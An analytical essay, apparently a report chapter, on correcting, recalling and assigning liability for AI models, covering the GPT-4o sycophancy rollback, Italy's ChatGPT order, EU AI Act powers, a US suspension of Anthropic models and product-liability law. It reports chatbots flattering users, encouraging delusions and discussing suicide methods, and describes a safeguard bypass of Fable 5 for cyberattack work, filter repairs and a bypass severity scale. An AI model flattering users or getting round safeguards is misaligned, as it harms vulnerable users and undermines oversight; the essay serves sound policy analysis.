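xAI could have switched off all editing of photographs of people while it worked on a reliable filter, as Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a repair. That would have inconvenienced people with harmless requests, but they would have lost only one feature for a while.

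### The case for releasing and correcting

OpenAI defends learning from release by arguing that no company can predict every problem. It says it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch, but that for subtler matters, such as tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". The April rollback partly supports this. Within days, users identified a fault that the company's measurements had missed, and OpenAI could act on their complaints almost immediately.

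The argument is weaker for harms that the company already knew about. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company also doesn't learn from a release about harms it is not looking for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for users in distress.

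A slower release would keep much of the benefit while exposing fewer people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Giving an update to 1% of them for several weeks would reach 5 million people, enough for obvious flattery to provoke complaints. The company would have to read what those people wrote and follow some of them over time, since just counting thumbs-up ratings would repeat the original mistake.

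Commercial pressure can also undo a correction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The April update had done well on the same kind of measure, though a company can pursue that goal without making its chatbot more flattering. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that a cautious developer might lose customers to a less cautious one. Public embarrassment encourages correction, and probably helps explain why OpenAI fixed such a visible fault so quickly.

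Developers are also reluctant to switch off a model because doing so can break the products customers have built on it. Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the company suspended both models after a government order. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow emergency corrections and require safety-critical customers to have a fallback. Such contracts would make it easier for a developer to act, although a customer could still sign one and neglect the fallback.

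People harmed before a correction may never learn that the model was at fault. An American carmaker must write to every registered owner about a safety defect. O'Brien and colleagues found that an AI developer's legal duties were unclear, and thought they would vary between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who use a model before retiring it, but the customer is often a company whose own users have never heard of the model. OpenAI explained the April fault on its website, where someone who had quit a job on ChatGPT's advice might not think to look. The company could use its account records to show everyone who used the faulty version a notice suggesting that they reconsider any important advice it gave them. The notice would cost very little to send, though OpenAI would need clinicians' help to word it for people whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged.

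## Government orders to restrict or withdraw AI models, from 2023

Developers usually decide when to correct a model they host, but in March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so in practice OpenAI had to block the service in Italy.

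Italy's data protection authority had opened an urgent investigation after heavy press coverage and a breach involving users' data and chat queries (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on them. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check that users were at least 13, as its own terms required. The order, dated March 30, took effect as soon as OpenAI received it.

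After a video meeting and an exchange of letters, the authority set terms for ChatGPT's return. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by April 30. The company had to explain its training to everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and let them object. It had to correct false personal information or, if that was technically impossible, erase the person's data. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and ask users in Italy for their age. The other two conditions were a national information campaign by May 15 and a plan for verifying ages by May 31.

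ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, which was 29 days after the order. A spokesperson said OpenAI had "addressed or clarified" the authority's concerns, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the changes included a form that let people across Europe keep their chats out of the training data.

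OpenAI could comply this quickly because most of the conditions required only notices and online forms. None required the company to retrain or delete the model, which the Garante believed had been trained without a proper legal basis. The conditions were much milder than the FTC's deletion orders and left the central complaint unresolved.

The temporary order changed the service within a month, but three years later no final ruling had settled whether the training was lawful. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that the case should have passed to Ireland's regulator, which became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024 because the company had its European base there. According to ADVANT Nctm's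 *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the Irish authority will presumably take up the allegations.

### The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The Garante could act only because ChatGPT used personal data. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives authorities powers over AI as a product, closer to NHTSA's powers over cars. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, meaning the applications that people use.

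The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that employers use to choose staff, software that public bodies use to decide on benefits, and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The FDA has so far only advised makers of medical AI to do this.

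Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities:

| What happened | Latest time to report after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of the law | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Another serious incident, such as a serious injury or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report an incident once it finds that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. This rule works well for a sudden failure but badly for a harm that shows up only as a pattern. In Michigan, each wrong fraud finding looked like an individual dispute, and a provider in that position might report nothing until somebody put the cases together. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must also avoid altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that wants to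 roll back a faulty version at once should therefore keep a copy of it.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If it does not, Article 79 lets a national authority order a correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days. If the provider ignores the order, the authority can ban the system from its national market. Other EU countries must then take similar measures, unless one of them or the European Commission objects within three months.

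Companies do not have to follow most of these rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up their authorities.

The postponement formally covers Article 20 but not Articles 72, 73 and 79. This makes little difference for Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems are also postponed. Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk, so authorities may be able to use it sooner.

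Article 111 is much more lenient towards systems already on the market. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless by August 2, 2030, but a private employer's hiring software has no such deadline.

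The exemption saves companies from redesigning products that may work well. But it gives them a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged, since a thorough repair could bring the product under the full rules. Britain's Medicines Act made a similar exception for older drugs.

Since December 2, 2026, a new rule has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse it learns about. When the Commission investigated X over Grok's image tool in January 2026, it had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). How much correction the rule requires depends partly on how the provider released the system, which is sensible because nobody can recall downloaded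 copies.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

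| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information |
| 92 | Test the model, with access to it through an interface or to its source code |
| 93 | Request that the developer comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

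The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's new powers as significant.

The European Commission's *Article 93* leaves some doubt about how much evidence a recall needs. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it can request a withdrawal or recall if that is "necessary and appropriate". A developer would probably argue in court that the more drastic step requires at least as much evidence.

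The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most applications built by the developer of the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. For these applications, the office can inspect a company's premises and add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies, or about €2.7 million a day for the same €20 billion company. The office must send the company its preliminary findings before ruling that an application breaks the law. This protects companies from careless decisions but makes the procedure poorly suited to emergencies.

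### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to September 1 and says the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies.

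The requests covered security, safety and copyright, and came a few weeks after well-publicised cybersecurity incidents at several AI laboratories, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On September 11 a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

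No order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model appears to have followed by early December. The Commission instead sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

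Several campaign groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to move from questioning developers to testing their models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, one of the groups, Pour Demain, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The group campaigns for strict enforcement, but it is right that verifying a company's answers takes many more experts than reading them.

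### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, weeks before the EU's powers were due to take effect, the US government took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline three days after their release. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

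| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Mythos 5 is back for approved users |

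The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. It did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. American hospitals and software companies therefore lost access too, although the order was not aimed at them.

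The government feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 do some cybersecurity work that its filters should have blocked. According to a Politico account cited by Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

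Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed no unusual ability, since several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. If so, suspending Fable gave little protection against that misuse, because an attacker could switch to another model. The government may still have had good reason to worry that the filter had other gaps, which could expose abilities the weaker models lacked.

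Anthropic worked with the government on the repair, a new automated filter that the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding, but gave no figure.

That missing figure matters because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million coding requests use the technique and the filter stops 99 of them. If it also wrongly stops an extra 1% of the rest, about 10,000 legitimate requests go to the weaker model. That could be justified if the filter prevents a serious attack, but it is harder to justify if the filter only blocks something that other models already do.

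Anthropic is the only source for the comparison with weaker models, the 99% block rate and the rise in wrongly blocked requests. It is also the only source for the claim that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in showing that the bypass was minor, although officials who had seen the evidence let the models return.

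The government attached conditions to lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. His department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to a letter seen by Reuters and cited in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

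Export controls were designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, so they are an awkward tool for correcting a faulty product. The Garante had published its reasons, a list of conditions and the route for an appeal, but outsiders learned about the American decision mostly from Anthropic and a leaked letter. They also had some reason to wonder about the motives behind it, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. None of this shows that the security concern was a pretext, but a published standard would have made the decision easier to judge.

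Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. The same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

### A scale for judging bypasses

Part of the disagreement in June was about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no common way to measure that. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on four points:

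| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

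On Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first criterion. Anthropic promises to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms that a bypass belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids.

A shared scale would help governments as well as companies, because officials could say in advance what score would justify a suspension. But the companies drafting it sell or host the models it would cover, so someone independent should at least assign the scores. The first criterion also has a weakness, because "existing tools" can do more as models improve. A bypass that would have seemed serious a year earlier could look minor even though it is just as useful to an attacker.

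### Proposals for American law

American states have concentrated on requiring developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

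California's reporting deadlines are at least as strict as most of the EU's, but the state defines an incident narrowly, around catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model. The flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have counted. Reporting an incident doesn't stop a model from being used, so someone still needs the authority to act on the report.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that companies could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature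 or enough votes to override his veto.

Amodei set out a broader plan that November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

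David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which could reflect a shared fear of the technology, a shared interest in keeping rivals out, or both. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and the company had just seen how much harm such an intervention could do. Limiting the rules to the few laboratories with the most capable models would answer much of Sacks's objection.

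### Approval before release or powers afterwards

Amodei's plan would let the government step in before a model exists, whereas the EU's recall power and the June order apply to models already on the market. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes prior approval for the largest AI projects. A developer would need a regulator's permission before large-scale training and again before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The proposal is based on how the FDA approves drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

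Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator that can only order recalls has to discover the fault itself, while people are already using the model. Requiring permission before training also addresses a danger that a recall cannot, because a developer can use a powerful model internally, or have it stolen, before selling anything. Salvador acknowledges that regulators would face serious difficulties in deciding what makes a model ready for release, testing it reliably and keeping the process from burdening models that are obviously safe.

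Those who prefer that regulators act after release can point out that approval before release misses many faults. The FDA licensed RotaShield and approved Vioxx, both of which were later withdrawn, and chatbots have far more uses than either. Waiting for approval also delays a product's benefits, and a developer can often correct a hosted model within hours of finding a fault.

How quickly a developer can correct the model makes a large difference to the value of a review. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, it is worth the delay if

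q × h × t > b × d

Here q is the chance that the review catches a serious fault, h is the harm the fault would do each day, and t is the number of days after release before somebody would correct the fault. The benefit people lose for each day of waiting is b, and the length of the review is d.

Suppose a 60-day review delays benefits worth $1 million a day and has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would do $50 million of harm a day. If the developer could correct a hosted model in five days, the review would prevent an expected $25 million of harm but cost $60 million in delayed benefits. If the model is downloadable and the harm would continue for a year, the review would prevent more than $1.8 billion of expected harm. The review would also be worthwhile for a hosted model that could do $10 billion of damage in a single day, because even a very fast correction would come too late.

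The formula also shows why approval would do little about slow harms. Loneliness or lost jobs might go uncorrected for years, which makes t very large, but a 60-day review would have almost no chance of catching them. Long-term monitoring is more useful for these harms, along with a regulator that can order a correction when the evidence arrives.

The United States already has a voluntary system somewhere between the two. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. After the suspension, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its models and safeguards. Officials may find faults this way, but the system cannot stop a developer that chooses not to take part.

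In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for more work on resilience, society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A hospital that repairs its software quickly and keeps good backups is better protected against an AI-assisted attack, whichever model the attacker uses, including a downloaded one.

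They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI's capabilities, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. But organisations that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to improve their defences, and attackers can act before they do. Governments therefore have good reason to require approval for the few releases that could do severe damage before anyone could correct them, especially releases of downloadable models. For most hosted models, a power to order corrections quickly, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would probably be enough.

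## Who pays for AI harm discovered late

A regulator that orders a correction protects future users, but somebody still has to compensate the people a model has already harmed. Compensation is hardest to settle when the harm takes years to appear and nobody could have foreseen it at release. In 1982 the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided that asbestos makers should pay even in such cases.

### The New Jersey asbestos ruling

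In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers exposed to asbestos, some perhaps as early as the 1930s, sued the manufacturers, as did the families of workers who had died. The manufacturers said American doctors had not recognised the danger of asbestos insulation until the 1960s. A Texas judge had already concluded that the industry could have known by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court nevertheless assumed the manufacturers were right so that it could decide whether ignorance of the danger was a defence, and ruled unanimously that it was not.

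Under strict liability, a company that behaved reasonably, and so was not negligent, can still be liable if its product was not reasonably safe. The court held that asbestos without a warning was unsafe regardless of what anyone knew about the danger. A maker can insure itself and add the cost to the price, which spreads the cost of injuries among those who profit from the product and those who use it. Makers also partly determine what scientists know about a product by choosing how much to spend on safety research, and liability gives them a reason to spend more. The judges also doubted that jurors could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

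The manufacturers replied that nobody can include an unknown hazard in a price, so insurers would raise premiums for everyone, including makers of harmless goods. The court saw some truth in this but preferred higher premiums to leaving the cost with the victims. The manufacturers also argued that liability cannot prevent a danger that nobody can discover. That argument has some merit for the original decision to sell, but a company that expects to pay for harm discovered late has a reason to keep looking for it after the sale.

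Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the mid-1980s some American companies stopped selling whooping cough vaccine because of lawsuits from parents who blamed it for their children's brain damage. Congress responded by creating the vaccine injury fund. Later research largely failed to confirm that the vaccine had caused the damage.

Two years after *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court was more lenient towards drugmakers in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey after her father, a doctor, gave her a tetracycline antibiotic between 1960 and 1963. The court held that drugmakers must warn only of dangers they knew about or should have known about from information they could reasonably obtain, but it made the company prove that such information had not been available.

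The evidence in *Feldman* shows how gradually a danger can become knowable. A 1956 study found that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice, and a 1959 article reported dark stains in 40 of 50 children given massive doses. Feldman's expert said Lederle, which made the tetracycline Declomycin, should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert said only controlled studies could show whether Declomycin stained permanent teeth, which take about two and a half years to come through. Lederle proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines in November 1962, but the FDA at first left Declomycin out for lack of evidence. The Declomycin warning appeared in December 1963, as Feldman's treatment was ending.

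### Europe's development-risk defence

The European Community's 1985 directive on defective products was a compromise. Producers had to pay for harm without proof of carelessness, but they could escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. Countries could reject this "development-risk defence", and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products.

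The defence is narrower than it sounds. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company itself knew. In 2001 an English judge found the national blood service liable for infecting patients with hepatitis C, even though it had no test that could detect the virus in a particular bag of blood. The defence failed because doctors already knew that some blood carried the virus. New Jersey's Supreme Court had ruled the other way on infected blood in 1975, mainly to protect an essential health service.

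Under the English reasoning, the defence would be hard to use for many AI faults. Developers know that chatbots sometimes invent facts or encourage delusions, so they could not escape liability by showing that nobody could predict which conversation would go wrong. The defence would be more useful for a kind of harm that no research had yet suggested.

### What the new directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text left out products launched on December 9 itself, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) added them.

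Software now counts as a product. This was disputed under the old rules, but the new ones cover AI and cloud services (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. No contract can exclude this liability. But a company selling an AI agent under its own brand does not have to repay money the agent loses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Loneliness without a medical condition and the loss of a job to automation would not qualify either.

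Under the old rules, a company could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It can no longer use that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is under its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so developers control the models they host. If an update made a model flatter its users, as one did with GPT-4o, and this injured somebody's mental health, the developer of a model released under the new rules could not defend itself by saying that the original version was safe.

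The development-risk defence remains, but the maker now has to consider knowledge that emerges while it controls the product. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January 2027 and leaves it running unchanged, and researchers could first discover a defect in 2030. The defence should fail against someone injured in 2031. The wording is less clear about someone injured in 2029. Read literally, it would deny the defence there too, because the defect became discoverable while the developer still controlled the model, but a court might think it unfair to judge the developer by later knowledge.

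It is also unclear how long a developer controls an open-weight model, since the developer can publish a patch but cannot install it on anyone's machine. If courts decide that control ends with the download, the developer will not be liable for missing updates, and its defence will depend on what scientists could have known at release. This would oddly favour the releases that are hardest to repair. The exemption for free and open-source software applies only outside commercial activity, so it probably would not protect a company that gives a model away to promote its business. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the maker's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer.

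A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But developers hold most of the evidence, so a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant material, such as safety tests or records of an update. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. In the Horizon cases, English courts instead presumed that the Post Office's software was working properly.

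The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

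### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and several will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, but Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4, according to Januschewsky. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules.

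In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company directly under the directive. Courts there must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The result of a claim could also depend on the country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the development-risk defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law continues to exclude it. A developer might therefore have to pay for an undiscoverable fault in Finland but not in Germany.

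The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argues that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not itself give injured people a right to compensation.

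Part of the debate concerns harm during testing, as *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes. Under the new directive, a developer has a defence if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. The rules might therefore not cover damage that an agent does to somebody's property during an internal test.

### How long a claim lasts

A person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Under the new directive, claims also normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if a latent personal injury prevented the person from suing within ten. A substantial modification restarts the expiry period, and DataGuidance notes that a software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

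| Model | Rules | Claims normally expire | Claims for latent personal injury expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in November 2026 | 1985 directive | November 2036 | November 2036 |
| Released in January 2027 | 2024 directive | January 2037 | January 2052 |
| The January 2027 model, if substantially modified in June 2030 | 2024 directive | June 2040 | June 2055 |

Somebody who used the January 2027 model and first learned of an injury and its cause in March 2040 could sue until March 2043. Somebody who first learned of them in 2051 would have only until January 2052. A user of the November 2026 model would have no claim under either directive in 2040, unless a substantial modification had brought the model under the new rules. Routine updates would not normally do that. Unless safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product in a way the maker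 did not foresee in its first risk assessment and creates or increases a hazard.

A 25-year limit would have been long enough for most DES daughters who developed cancer, but not for those diagnosed in their forties. It would exclude many people with mesothelioma, which can appear 50 years after exposure. Because the period starts when the product goes on the market, someone who started using the January 2027 model in January 2032 would have only 20 years left.

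### Chatbots in American courts

Product liability in the United States is mostly a matter of state law, and many states require a company to warn users about a danger it discovers after a sale. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which courts often follow, recommends this duty when the company knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify users who are unaware of it, and can warn them effectively. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. An AI developer with account records could usually identify its users and warn them effectively. The restatement does not generally require a recall unless the government has ordered one.

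These rules help chatbot users only if courts treat the chatbot as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not strictly liable for a mushroom guide after readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the complaint was about the book's ideas, which were not a product. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product. A chatbot resembles both the book and the software, because people can object to its answers or to its design.

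Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design had caused his death.

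Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and that its design encouraged dependence. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Florida ruling does not bind other courts, and as of late 2026 no nationwide rule appears to settle whether a chatbot is a product.

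Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create such a rule. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Like the AI Safety Board bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Durbin is retiring from the Senate that month.

### Proving a widespread, slow harm

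Both families had records of the conversations before a death. Most victims of a widespread, slow harm would have much weaker evidence. If p₁ and p₂ are again the rates of harm without and with the model, a rough estimate of the chance that the model caused one user's harm is

(p₂ − p₁) / p₂

A model that raises the yearly rate of a harm from 1.0% to 1.1% harms 100,000 of its 100 million users each year. Another million would have suffered the same harm anyway, so each of the 1.1 million has only a 9% chance of having been harmed by the model. Every claim would probably fail even the EU's easier test, which requires showing that a link is likely. That chance would reach 50% only if the model doubled the risk. People with mesothelioma can prove the cause more easily, because asbestos causes most cases.

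A court or legislature could instead award everybody about 9% of their loss. If the average loss is €10,000, each person would receive about €909 and the developer would pay €1 billion, the cost of the harm it caused. In 1980 California's Supreme Court took a related approach for DES daughters who could not identify the maker of their mothers' pills, letting them recover from several manufacturers in proportion to market share. That approach could help somebody who used several chatbots, but they would first have to show that chatbots caused the injury.

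### When the maker cannot pay

A developer may have gone bankrupt by the time anyone recognises the harm. The new directive lets people claim from certain other companies, such as the importer of a foreign product, but those may have closed too. Insurance can help, but it works best when claims are independent.

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI and each has a 1% chance each year of a €10 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, insurers should expect to pay €100 million a year, and €200 million would cover the claims in more than 99% of years. If all the companies use one model and a single fault causes every claim, the average cost is the same, but insurers would owe €10 billion about once a century.

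Some insurers have excluded AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warned that the new liability law could leave gaps in companies' existing cover.

Slow harms are especially hard to insure against because many policies cover only claims that people make during the policy year. An insurer that sees early evidence of harm can add an exclusion at the next renewal, before most victims know they are ill. Other policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, no matter when people claim. Those give better protection, but insurers and companies can argue for years about when a slow injury happened, as they did over asbestos.

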